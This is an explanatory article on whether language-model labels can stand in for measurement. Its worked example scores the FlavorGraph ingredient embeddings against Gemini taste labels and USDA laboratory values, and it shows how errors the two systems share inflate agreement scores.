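# Language-model labels as ground truth: how far they can stand in for measurement, and what shared training text does to the result

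## What it means to use a model's label as a measurement

In *Epicure*, Radzikowski and Chen (2026) asked Google's large language model Gemini 3.1 Pro how sweet each of 1,032 ingredients is. They used its answers to score a second model, FlavorGraph, which represents each ingredient as a list of 300 numbers learned from recipes and food chemistry.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue and answer text. Researchers in many fields now use LLMs to label data. The model reads an item, such as an ingredient, a document or an X-ray report, and returns a category or a number, which the researchers treat as the truth when they score something else, such as a second model. This costs less than having a trained panel taste a thousand ingredients. Whether the labels count as measurements depends on whether they vary with the property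 they name and on why the two models agree when they do, and researchers can't determine either from the final score.

The property, here how sweet an ingredient tastes, is distinct from the LLM label, which is the category or score that a language model (the labeller) assigns. Both are distinct from the evaluated model, the system whose quality somebody wants to know, here FlavorGraph. The scoring calculation uses the labels and the evaluated model's output, but not the property itself. A proxy label is one that stands in for a measurement nobody made, and Radzikowski and Chen use the term for their labels. They say a match between the labels and FlavorGraph shows that two independently trained systems agree, and that it is not a sensory test. The main question here is how independent two models can be when both learned from human writing.

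Anyone who uses a label as a measurement has to define the property being measured. Even for a property as plain as a person's height, Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, ask whether to include shoes or hair, and how to treat someone who uses a wheelchair. Sweetness could mean sugar by weight or the taste on the tongue, and lemons, which contain some sugar but taste sour, come out differently on the two. A label may be a good measure of one and a poor measure of the other.

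### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if the labeller gives the same answer when asked again. It is valid to the degree that it tracks the property it names. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, attribute unreliability to random error, which varies from one try to the next, and invalidity to systematic error, which pushes the same way every time. They also observe that research on language models as graders has looked mostly at consistency and much less at validity.

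Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. Jacobs and Wallach treat each measurement of a height as the true height plus an error, and the average of many measurements approaches the true height if the ruler has no bias. If the ruler is missing its first two centimetres, the average approaches a figure two centimetres too high. Self-reported heights on dating websites are also biased, because people overstate them, men more than women, and asking each person ten times would not correct this.

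Running a prompt again can reproduce the same error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that repeated samples from one prompt measure only the randomness in how the model picks its words. Researchers have to vary the wording of the instruction to learn whether the decision depends on it, and they need correct answers to check whether the decision is right.

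Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges by having each one read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with themselves across runs at above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but both strongly favoured answers because of their position on the page. Every pair was shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but for Qwen 3 8B the split was roughly 69 to 31. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its choices would not measure the quality of the answers at all. The high self-agreement is not very surprising, since the researchers ran every model at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from its answers.

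Zhu shows that a reliability statistic can reflect the answers being graded rather than the grader's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists, and a standard coefficient for how strongly checklist items correlate with one another was 0.5223 on its verdicts. On perfectly correct verdicts for the same answers, it was 0.5231. The coefficient therefore mostly reflected the batch of answers. In simulation, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved it from 0.01 to 0.68, while the grader's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

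### Two measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation puts two lists of scores into rank order and measures how well the orders match, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Cohen's kappa is for categories, and measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them uses each category. Suppose two raters each call 80% of documents relevant. By luck alone they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.53. Norman and colleagues report a similar drop on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, where 85% raw agreement goes with a kappa of about 0.48. (Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people scored as ties, which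 probably explains part of the gap.)

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from a mistaken belief both raters share. Spearman's correlation doesn't correct for shared mistakes either.

### How a shared error raises a score

A small model makes the size of the problem visible. Let T be the true sweetness of an ingredient. Let S be whatever the text that both systems learned from conveys about sweetness apart from the truth: a consistent tilt in how people write about food. Then write the evaluated model's output E and the label L as

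E = aT + bS + noise

L = cT + dS + noise

The number a measures how strongly the evaluated model follows the truth, and b measures how strongly it follows the tilt. The numbers c and d measure the same things for the label. We scale all the variables, including E and L, to a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and assume that T, S and the two noise terms are uncorrelated with each other.

With that scaling, the correlation of E and L is simply the average of their product. Multiply out the two lines. The product of aT and cT averages to ac, because T has variance 1, and the product of bS and dS averages to bd. Every other term multiplies two uncorrelated things and averages to zero. That leaves

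corr(E, L) = ac + bd

The part ac is agreement because both systems are right. The part bd is shared error, where both systems are wrong in the same direction, but the calculation still counts it as success.

If a = c = 0.6 and b = d = 0.5, the evaluated model scores 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 against the labels. If the evaluated model barely tracks sweetness, with a = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, it still scores 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31. Against a laboratory or panel measurement that loads 0.9 on T and not at all on S, the model would score 0.9a, which is 0.54 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

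| Evaluated model | Score against LLM labels | Score against a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the property fairly well (a = 0.6) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Barely follows it (a = 0.1) | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The two references give similar answers for the better model, so a reader who relied on the 0.61 would not be far wrong, but they differ by a factor of more than three for the poor model. A significance test would not reveal this disagreement, because with about a thousand ingredients a correlation of 0.31 is about ten standard errors from zero.

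The labels can also rank models in the wrong order. A perfect model, with a = 1 and b = 0, scores 0.60 against these labels, slightly less than the 0.61 of the flawed model that shares the labeller's tilt. We also can't tell from a single score which kind of model produced it. A score of 0.31 could come from a model with a = 0.1 and a full share of the tilt, or from one with a of about 0.52 and no tilt.

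(The formula is exact for the ordinary, Pearson correlation. On ranks the figures shift a little. If all the variables follow a bell curve, Spearman's correlation comes to about 0.59 where the formula gives 0.61.)

In the same notation, two runs of the labeller correlate at c² + d² if the noise in the label is fresh on each run. With c = 0.1 and d = 0.95, the runs would correlate at 0.91 even though each correlates with sweetness at only 0.1. Averaging many runs removes the noise but leaves T and S in the same proportions. With c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, averaging raises the label's correlation with the truth from 0.60 to about 0.77, but it also raises the poor model's score from 0.31 to about 0.40.

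Nutrition researchers faced this problem long before language models. They want to know how well a food questionnaire tracks what people eat, and they often check it against interviews about the previous day's meals. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard method that adds a third instrument, usually a biological marker from blood or urine. If the three instruments have independent errors, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with the truth, so researchers can calculate the questionnaire's correlation with the truth from the three pairwise correlations. But questionnaires and interviews share errors. If we apply the method to the better model above, with the model as the questionnaire, the LLM label as the interview and the laboratory measurement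 as the marker, it gives a correlation with the truth of 0.78 when the actual correlation is 0.60. Some nutrition researchers instead treat the method's answer as an upper limit and the questionnaire's plain correlation with the marker as a lower one. Here that would give a rather wide range, from 0.54 to 0.78.

Yes-or-no labels behave the same way. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a worked example in which blood culture finds half of true infections and raises no false alarms, while a new test finds 80%. If the two miss patients independently, the new test picks up 80% of the culture-positive patients, which is the right figure. If the new test misses only patients whom culture also misses, it picks up all the culture-positive patients, and its 20% miss rate goes undetected.

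### Whether models really share errors

This matters because evidence suggests that b and d are often not close to zero in practice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among more accurate models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.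 A more accurate labeller therefore makes fewer mistakes, but another accurate model is more likely to share the mistakes it does make.

More recent studies also find that different models make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other studies and probably other questions.

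These results show that errors are shared, but not that shared training text causes them. People also choose well-designed wrong options, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. The cause doesn't affect the score, because bd enters the sum wherever S comes from, but it matters when choosing a remedy.

The obvious remedy is to use a panel of models from different companies, in the hope that their biases cancel out. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that each asked whether one sentence follows from another. The reference standard (whatever a study treats as the truth) was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Under a formula from survey sampling, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more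 models with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 51 items may contain sentences that people also read in more than one way. Even so, the panel beat its best single member by only 0.2 percentage points.

The formula suggests a limit on how well any way of combining the labels can separate T from S. If T and S swap roles, so that a changes places with b and c with d, the correlation stays the same, so agreement between models cannot show which factor is the truth. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, build a statistical model of much this form, with one factor for true quality and others for influences that several judges share, and they name common training data among the sources of correlated error. To identify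 the quality factor, they assume that it produces the strongest common variation. Their method cut error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks, so the assumption must often be reasonable. Where it may fail, one of their fallbacks is a small set of items that people have rated. Items that somebody has measured or coded independently of the labeller form a validation sample. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot assess a labeller's errors at all without one.

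The comparison needs a reference that does not load on S, and human ratings may not qualify, since people read the same cookbooks. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that an LLM that repeats its human annotators' errors simply agrees with them, and that every test built on human annotation has this weakness. Similarly, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scorers blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

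### Shared text is often true

Overlap in training text does not always spoil a score. People write that honey is sweet because they have tasted it. Two models that learned this from the same thousand recipes agree because the recipes are right, and in the formula their shared reading appears as a high a and a high c. S covers only what remains after the truth is accounted for. If the text were perfectly accurate, nothing would remain, and even total overlap would not inflate the score.

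Shared training text inflates a score only where the text misrepresents the property being measured, and how often it does varies by subject. Vanilla is a plausible example for sweetness, because writers mention it alongside cakes and custards, but pure vanilla extract tastes bitter. If a labeller and an evaluated model both rated vanilla as sweet, their agreement would reflect its association with desserts rather than its taste. Table sugar is both described as sweet and sweet to taste, so shared text would not inflate the score there.

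The definition of the property also matters. If we want to know which cuisine people associate with an ingredient, what people write is a large part of the answer, so little of the text counts as tilt. But only a chemical analysis can settle how many grams of sugar the ingredient contains, and what people write about that is secondhand evidence of varying quality.

### Four routes of overlap

The labeller and the evaluated model can come to share information in several ways.

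- The labeller has seen the answers, because the items and their correct labels were in its training text, as Ludwig and colleagues suspect of datasets that economists use.
- Both models read the same sources, and Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn that reserving a separate family of models for grading may not prevent this, since training collections overlap across families.
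- One model learned from the other's output, for instance when a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, mistakes included.
- The labeller is a component of the evaluated system or prepared its data, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash cleaned up FlavorGraph's ingredient list before its sibling Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the result.

These cases affect the sum ac + bd differently. A labeller trained on the published answers has a high c on those items and perhaps a much lower one on new items, so it performs better in testing than in use. Training both models on the same sources produces shared-text leakage, the bd term, along with whatever true knowledge the sources contain. If one model is trained on the other's output, it can also pick up errors peculiar to its teacher. The two noise terms are then correlated, and ac + bd understates the agreement. Scoring a system with labels from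 a model that is part of it, or that helped to build it, is circular evaluation. A system that merely passes on the labeller's answers scores close to 1 whatever property is being measured.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these applies, because many developers keep their training data secret. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

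## Taste labels for food ingredients, checked against laboratory values

In an April 2026 paper, Radzikowski and Chen scored FlavorGraph against Gemini's labels and against laboratory values for the sugar, sodium, water and other contents of the same ingredients. Comparing the scores can help reveal errors that FlavorGraph and Gemini share, since these should raise the score against labels but not the score against laboratory values. Radzikowski and Chen conclude that their findings about FlavorGraph are not an artefact of LLM labelling. The laboratory values support this conclusion for nutrients. The paper has little evidence on the separate question of whether Gemini's taste labels are accurate.

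### How FlavorGraph represents an ingredient

Park and colleagues built FlavorGraph in 2021 from more than a million recipes and FlavorDB, a database of flavour molecules. They first made a network of 6,653 ingredients and 1,561 molecules. It links ingredients that occur together in recipes, and links ingredients to the molecules they contain. Only 416 of the ingredients are linked to molecules.

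A program then takes random walks through the network, stepping from node to node along the links. A training procedure from language modelling gives each node a vector (the list of 300 numbers) and adjusts the vectors so that nodes close together on the walks become similar. The training uses no information about how anything tastes. Butter and flour should end up near each other because recipes combine them. The vector of an ingredient with no molecule links can still reflect some chemistry, because a walk can reach the ingredient through a neighbour that has them.

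The ingredient list had to be cleaned before labelling because it included aluminium foil, bleach and a toothpick, along with 138 kinds of beef. Radzikowski and Chen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove brand names and quantities, delete non-ingredients and merge duplicates. A person then reviewed the result, typically changing 5 to 10% of the entries. The final list had 1,032 ingredients. Each merged entry's vector is the average of the original entries' vectors.

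The entries that Gemini merged often had little in common. Among the 50 ingredients with the most variants, two variants of the same ingredient had an average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for two ingredients picked at random. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Averaging removes a lot of this scatter, which is probably why most results improved after curation.

### Gemini's labels

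Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the ingredients on 15 dimensions: the five basic tastes, six textures, chilli heat in Scoville units, climate of origin, degree of industrial processing, and regional cuisine for ingredients distinctive enough to signal one. Each request contained a batch of ingredients (50 according to the methods section, 25 according to the appendix). For taste, Gemini chose from five levels, from "none" to "very high". Its instructions were to rate the ingredient's inherent taste and ignore how recipes use it.

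The paper's evidence that these labels are good is a spot check, which is weak because many of the ingredients checked also appear in the prompts next to the right answer. One prompt gives lemon as an example of a sour ingredient and coffee and dark chocolate as bitter ones, and a table of sample labels shows that Gemini gave all three the same labels. The cuisine check has the same flaw. Miso, lemongrass, chipotle, za'atar and ranch dressing all received the expected region, but the prompt had listed each of them under that region.

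Among the sample labels, Gemini gave wasabi zero Scoville units, which is correct because wasabi's heat does not come from capsaicin. It also labelled vanilla as bitter and not at all sweet, despite vanilla's association with desserts. Other labels look wrong. Gemini called olive oil "very wet", although the prompt defines wetness as perceived water content and oil contains almost no water. It also answered that almonds are not crunchy. It rated sugar "hard" on the graded scale but answered no when a second prompt asked whether sugar is hard. About twenty examples are too few to show how common such errors are.

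The larger problem, which Radzikowski and Chen list as a limitation, is that FlavorGraph and Gemini were trained on overlapping internet text, including recipe websites and food science writing, so information may have leaked between them. This fits poorly with their description of the two systems as independently trained. They use the laboratory check to address the problem and add that panels of human tasters would strengthen the case.

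### From labels to a score

FlavorGraph has no output for sweetness, so Radzikowski and Chen had to construct one. They averaged the vectors of all the ingredients that Gemini labelled "very high" for sweetness, averaged the vectors of those it labelled "none", and drew a line from the second average to the first:

axis = (average of "very high" vectors − average of "none" vectors), scaled to length 1

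score of an ingredient = its vector · axis

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products, which gives the ingredient's position along the line. The researchers then computed Spearman's correlation between these positions and Gemini's five levels across all ingredients.

This calculation uses the labels twice, first to draw the axis and then to test it. With 300 dimensions, the axis can fit quirks of the particular ingredients used to draw it. Radzikowski and Chen therefore also report a cross-validated correlation. They drew the axis from nine tenths of the ingredients, measured the correlation on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different splits.

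| Dimension | Ingredients | Correlation with labels | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli heat | 57 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Climate, tropical to subarctic | 509 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Umami | 1,032 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Salty | 1,032 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sweet | 1,032 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Industrial processing | 1,032 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Bitter | 1,032 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sour | 1,032 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Cross-validation hardly changes the results for umami, salty and sweet, but it removes most of the result for chilli heat. The heat axis runs from the average vector of the mildest third of 57 ingredients to that of the hottest third, with 19 ingredients in each. Each of these ingredients contributes to the average at its own end, which pulls its score in the right direction whether or not the vectors contain any information about heat. By a rough calculation, random vectors spread evenly over 300 dimensions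 would give a correlation of about 0.87, falling to about 0.77 over the equivalent of 100 dimensions and about 0.66 over 50. Most or all of the 0.76 correlation for heat could therefore come from the procedure itself.

For heat, 0.20 seems the best estimate, though with only 57 ingredients it is hard to distinguish from zero. Radzikowski and Chen think the true figure lies somewhere between 0.20 and 0.76, and they attribute part of the drop to test groups of only about six ingredients. Small groups make each measurement noisy, but the noise goes in both directions and should mostly cancel over 200 measurements.

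Sour and bitter failed the test altogether, so Radzikowski and Chen asked Gemini a simpler yes-or-no question about whether each ingredient is notably sour or notably bitter. On axes drawn from these answers, the "yes" ingredients averaged 0.84 standard deviations above the "no" ingredients for sour and 0.91 for bitter. Both figures fell to 0.58 under cross-validation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.58 means a random sour ingredient scores higher than a random non-sour one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

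They take this as evidence that FlavorGraph records sourness and bitterness as present or absent rather than by degree. That may be right, but the new prompt also asked about a different property. The graded prompt had excluded use in recipes, while the yes/no prompt asked about each ingredient "as it is typically used in cooking". FlavorGraph learned from recipes, so the second wording may suit it better. Splitting the original five levels into two groups would help separate these explanations.

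The taste axes also overlap a good deal. Umami and salty point in similar directions, and sweet points away from both. After controlling for the other four taste axes, umami's correlation with its labels falls from 0.50 to 0.15, and sweet's from 0.39 to 0.28. Much of the umami result therefore seems to reflect a general difference between ingredients for savoury cooking and ingredients for desserts. A model that used only this difference would predict sweetness fairly well, because most dessert ingredients are sweet, but it would probably rate vanilla and baking powder as sweet when they are not.

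### The laboratory values

For the laboratory check, Radzikowski and Chen looked up their 1,032 ingredients in FoodData Central, the food composition database of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and in FooDB, a database of the compounds in food. They found 712 of them in FoodData Central and 770 in FooDB.

For tastes and moisture, they then kept the axis defined by Gemini's labels and correlated each ingredient's position on it with the measured amount of a substance. For five nutritional values, they instead drew a new axis from the laboratory data, between the third of ingredients with the lowest measured values and the third with the highest.

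| Laboratory value | What defines the axis | Ingredients | Correlation | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugars (USDA) | Gemini's sweet labels | 416 | 0.41 | – |
| Sodium (USDA) | Gemini's salty labels | 684 | 0.29 | – |
| Glutamic acid (FooDB) | Gemini's umami labels | 494 | 0.24 | – |
| Water (USDA) | Gemini's moisture labels | 712 | 0.40 | – |
| Protein (USDA) | Laboratory values | 712 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
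| Carbohydrates (USDA) | Laboratory values | 712 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Energy (USDA) | Laboratory values | 712 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Fibre (USDA) | Laboratory values | 670 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Fat (USDA) | Laboratory values | 712 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The abstract describes the USDA comparison as "involving no LLM at any stage", which is true only of how the nutrient axes were drawn and of the values compared with them. The taste and moisture axes depend on Gemini's labels. In every row, an LLM also helped decide which ingredients stayed in the list and which vectors went into each average. Where simple rules could not find an ingredient in a database, a Google model proposed up to five candidate entries and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one or none.

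The name matching probably did little harm. As Radzikowski and Chen argue, the LLM only chose a row in the database, and the number in that row does not come from an LLM. A bad match gives an ingredient some other food's protein content, which would usually weaken the correlation.

The effect of curation is harder to judge. The same tests on the original 6,653 entries, matched to the databases in the same way, give 0.30 for protein, 0.34 for carbohydrates, 0.31 for energy, 0.27 for fibre and 0.21 for fat. These are the closest the paper comes to a result without an LLM. They are well above chance but lower than the results after curation, though the original entries include beef 138 times. For sugars, curation made almost no difference (0.40 before and 0.41 after).

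Laboratory values are a better reference standard than labels for this purpose, but the databases that hold them have gaps and errors. Only 416 of the 712 matched ingredients entered the sugar comparison. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) cites an evaluation of SR Legacy, one of the two USDA collections behind these figures, which found that it lacked values for every one of 40 essential nutrients in some foods and was about 70% complete in the average food group. The paper also describes entries in a Spanish database whose fatty acids add up to more than 100 grams per 100 grams of food.

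Even so, the nutrient result is good evidence that FlavorGraph follows composition to some extent. The laboratory values do not come from recipes, so shared text cannot explain why they agree with FlavorGraph. Radzikowski and Chen plausibly suggest that they agree because composition limits what a cook can do with an ingredient. Cooks build meals around high-protein ingredients and fry in high-fat ones, and recipes record these habits. The relationship is modest, though, since a correlation of 0.40 would let someone correctly guess which of two random ingredients has more protein only about 64% of the time.

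### Ingredients with and without molecule links

FlavorGraph's training network contained 1,561 molecules as well as recipes. Radzikowski and Chen checked the molecules and found that sucrose, glucose, fructose, sodium and water are not among them, so FlavorGraph's agreement with the laboratory values can't be explained by the network listing which ingredients contain those sugars. The network does include glutamic acid, some other amino acids (the building blocks of protein) and 35 fatty acids.

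They then compared the 308 curated ingredients that have direct molecule links with the 724 that do not. They call this an ablation, which usually means removing part of a system and retraining it, but they used the same vectors for both groups.

| Laboratory value | With molecule links | Without molecule links |
|---|---|---|
| Sugars | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Glutamic acid | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Protein | 0.47 | 0.48 |
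| Fat | 0.51 | 0.40 |

There was no list of sugary ingredients, so FlavorGraph's agreement with measured sugar cannot come from one, and none of the four results requires direct links to molecules. These numbers don't support some of the paper's stronger conclusions. Radzikowski and Chen write that the sweetness signal comes entirely from recipes, but most of the molecules are aroma compounds, many of them fruity, and fruit contains sugar, so a link to a fruity aroma could carry information about sugar. They also read the gap for glutamic acid as a sign of a chemical route to umami, but the gaps for sugars, glutamic acid and fat are all within about 1.7 standard errors of zero, so chance could have produced any of them.

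Radzikowski and Chen ran a stricter test the following month, in a second *Epicure* paper, by training a model on recipes alone, using a new collection. The model's vectors predicted eight USDA nutrient values with an average cross-validated correlation of 0.41, so recipes alone are evidently enough to predict these values to some extent.

The worry about the labels remains. If FlavorGraph learned about sweetness from recipes, it learned from the same kind of text that Gemini was trained on. A model that learned about sweetness only from molecules would have been a more independent check on Gemini.

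### What a chemical analysis can settle

Chemical analysis measures what an ingredient contains, which only partly determines how it tastes. Radzikowski and Chen explain the low correlation of 0.29 by pointing out that bread and cheese contain plenty of sodium without tasting especially salty. Compounds other than glutamic acid also produce umami. Measuring perceived taste requires enough people to taste the ingredients under controlled conditions.

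Most of the texture labels can't be checked against composition data either. Water content is a fair check on moisture, and fat content would be one on fattiness, but hardness, crunchiness and chewiness depend on how a food deforms and breaks. The results for these three textures were among the most impressive in the paper, but they rest on Gemini's labels alone. Hard ingredients, for example, averaged 1.26 standard deviations above the others on the hardness axis (0.84 under cross-validation).

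The same goes for cuisine. Gemini gave 522 ingredients at least one of seven regional tags. For savoury ingredients with a tag, an average of 43% of their ten nearest neighbours in FlavorGraph shared it, about six times the rate for random neighbours. No laboratory could confirm or refute these tags. Shared training text is less of a worry for cuisine than for taste, but recipes from each region would still be a better reference than one model's tags.

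The paper does not compare its sour axis or its heat axis with laboratory measurements, although these were two of the results most in need of support. Laboratories routinely measure acidity and can calculate Scoville heat from the amount of capsaicin in a sample, so these comparisons could have settled some of the questions the paper leaves open.

Subtracting the laboratory scores from the label scores does not give a reliable estimate of shared error. For umami, the correlation was 0.50 with the labels and 0.24 with glutamic acid, a gap of 0.26. For sweetness, the gap is about zero, but this does not show that there is no shared error. One reason is the difference between what a substance does and how people perceive it. Another is that the label scores cover all 1,032 ingredients, while the laboratory scores cover only 494 for glutamic acid and 416 for USDA sugars. The missing ingredients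 are not a random selection. Many belong to particular regional cuisines, such as gochujang and ras el hanout, or are mixtures, such as Worcestershire sauce.

Even on identical samples the gap would be ambiguous. In terms of the shared-error formula, suppose that FlavorGraph tracks umami at 0.6, has no errors in common with Gemini, and glutamic acid tracks umami at only 0.4. That gives scores of 0.50 and 0.24. Now suppose that FlavorGraph tracks umami at 0.3, owes half of its label score to shared error, and glutamic acid tracks umami at 0.8. That gives 0.50 and 0.24 as well. (The label itself tracks umami at 0.83 in both cases.)

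### Testing the labels themselves

A direct test of Gemini's sweetness labels would rank the 416 ingredients that have a USDA sugar value, once by sugar and once by label, and correlate the two rankings. Radzikowski and Chen had both sets of values. They report the correlation of each with FlavorGraph's sweet axis (0.39 and 0.41), but not the correlation between the two.

Those two correlations put almost no limit on the missing one, between the labels and measured sugar. If we picture each column as an arrow, with the correlation between two columns as the cosine of the angle between their arrows, the labels lie about 67 degrees from FlavorGraph's axis and measured sugar about 66 degrees. The label and sugar arrows could be on the same side of that axis and nearly coincide, or on opposite sides and 133 degrees apart. So their correlation could be anything from −0.68 to almost 1, even if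 we assume that the 0.39 would hold for the 416 ingredients. Nobody expects it to be negative, but we can't determine from the published figures whether the labeller is mediocre or excellent.

The sweet axis is also a poor test of the labels because it depends only on the ingredients at the two ends of the scale. If Gemini had assigned "low", "moderate" and "high" at random to the ingredients in between, neither the axis nor its correlation with sugar would change.

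The direct comparison would also help us estimate shared error, because we could calculate how far FlavorGraph and Gemini still agree once sugar content is held constant. If the labels correlate with sugar at 0.8, the remaining agreement is 0.11, and if they correlate at 0.5, it is 0.23. Some of this agreement would come from real sweetness that sugar content misses, so the figure would probably overstate the shared error, but it would give a rough upper limit.

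Nutrition researchers have directly compared models' answers with reference values, though for nutrients rather than tastes. In *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the energy and 14 nutrients in 100 grams of each of 299 common Chinese foods, and compared the answers with the Chinese Food Composition Table. Each model answered three times, so the researchers could measure consistency separately from accuracy. Agreement was excellent for energy, by a measure that, unlike a rank correlation, falls when a model's figures are all too high or all too low.

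*NutriMLLM* (2026) has an even broader design. The researchers give each model only the name of a food, ask for 65 nutrient values, and score the answers against a USDA database. The models include GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the models don't have to interpret a photograph or estimate a portion, the task is close to labelling a list of ingredients.

Public composition tables may well be in the models' training text, so these tests could overstate the models' accuracy. The models may do much worse on gochujang or ras el hanout, which the rules and models in *Epicure* could not match to the databases.

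A model's accuracy can also vary greatly from one property to the next. In *Personalized Medicine in Urolithiasis*, Aiumtrakul and colleagues had four chatbots sort 539 foods into low, moderate and high levels of oxalate, a substance that contributes to kidney stones. Bard was right for 84% of foods, Bing Chat for 60%, GPT-4 for 52% and GPT-3.5 for 49%. All four did worse on foods with more oxalate, which would fit a tendency to default to "low" in uncertain cases. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* summarises a similar study in which GPT-4 reached 81% for potassium and Bard reached 100% for phosphorus.

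These chatbots are long out of date, and their successors probably do better. But GPT-4 scored 81% on potassium and 52% on oxalate, which people write about far less. Good results for energy or sugar therefore wouldn't show that bitterness labels are accurate.

Current models still make systematic errors when they estimate the contents of a particular meal. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) compared estimates from photographs with what participants in a feeding trial ate. All eight models underestimated daily protein, by 3% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 29% (Claude Haiku 5.5). The underestimate was larger for protein-rich meals, and the study suggests that the models use typical values instead of estimating the meal shown. Individual errors were large even where the average error was small, with Gemini 4 Argon's errors for single days mostly falling between −46% and +40%.

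Labelling ingredients is easier in this respect, because the user wants a typical value for the ingredient. A model that tends towards the typical could still mislabel an ingredient that is unusual for its kind, as avocado is among fruits, and two models could easily share this error.

### The follow-up and its sensory scores

The second *Epicure* paper, from May 2026, relies on LLMs more heavily. Radzikowski and Chen gathered 4.14 million recipes from 11 sources, more than half from one English collection and over a third from one Chinese collection. Anthropic's Claude Opus translated the ingredient names into English. It also did most of the work of reducing about 200,000 names to 1,790 ingredients, tagged the ingredients by cuisine, and matched them to USDA and FlavorDB entries.

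They trained three models on this material, differing only in their random walks. Cooc's walks go between ingredients that share recipes, Chem's walks all pass through flavour molecules, and Core mixes both kinds. They tested each model on 35 properties, which they call probes, again by fitting a linear model to the vectors and cross-validating.

| Probes | Reference standard | Cooc | Core | Chem |
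|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 aroma categories, such as citrus | FlavorDB or Claude | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 5 basic tastes | FlavorDB or Claude | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 8 nutrients | USDA | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 8 regional cuisines | Claude's tags | 2.43 | 2.70 | 3.07 |

(The cuisine row gives differences between groups in standard deviations, and the other rows give average correlations.)

The reference for the nutrient probes is the USDA data, and for the cuisine probes it is Claude's tags, but the reference for the aroma and taste probes is less clear. According to the methods section, the sensory labels come from matching ingredients to FlavorDB, and a figure caption cites FlavorDB as the source of the 14 aroma categories. But the declaration of AI use at the end of the paper credits Claude with "generation of the sensory scores used as direction-quality ground truth". The direction-quality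 tests are these 35 probes, and only the 19 aroma and taste probes are sensory, so Claude's scores must be the reference for some or all of those 19.

FlavorDB may have supplied the aroma categories and Claude the five tastes, which are not among the categories in the training network. Elsewhere in the analysis, Radzikowski and Chen list LLM sensory scores separately from compound-based scores, so both kinds seem to exist. But they describe the taste probes as compound-based too, and the main text doesn't make clear where the taste labels came from. The number of ingredients behind each probe would be a useful clue, because only 525 of the 1,790 ingredients have a FlavorDB entry.

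Neither answer would make the aroma probes an independent test. If Claude produced the scores, the same model translated and sorted the ingredients and supplied the scores used to test the result, which comes close to circular evaluation. If FlavorDB produced them, Core and Chem were trained on molecules carrying the same categories that the probes test, and Radzikowski and Chen call these probes "baked-in". In that case, Cooc's 0.28 would be the only aroma score that doesn't benefit from this overlap.

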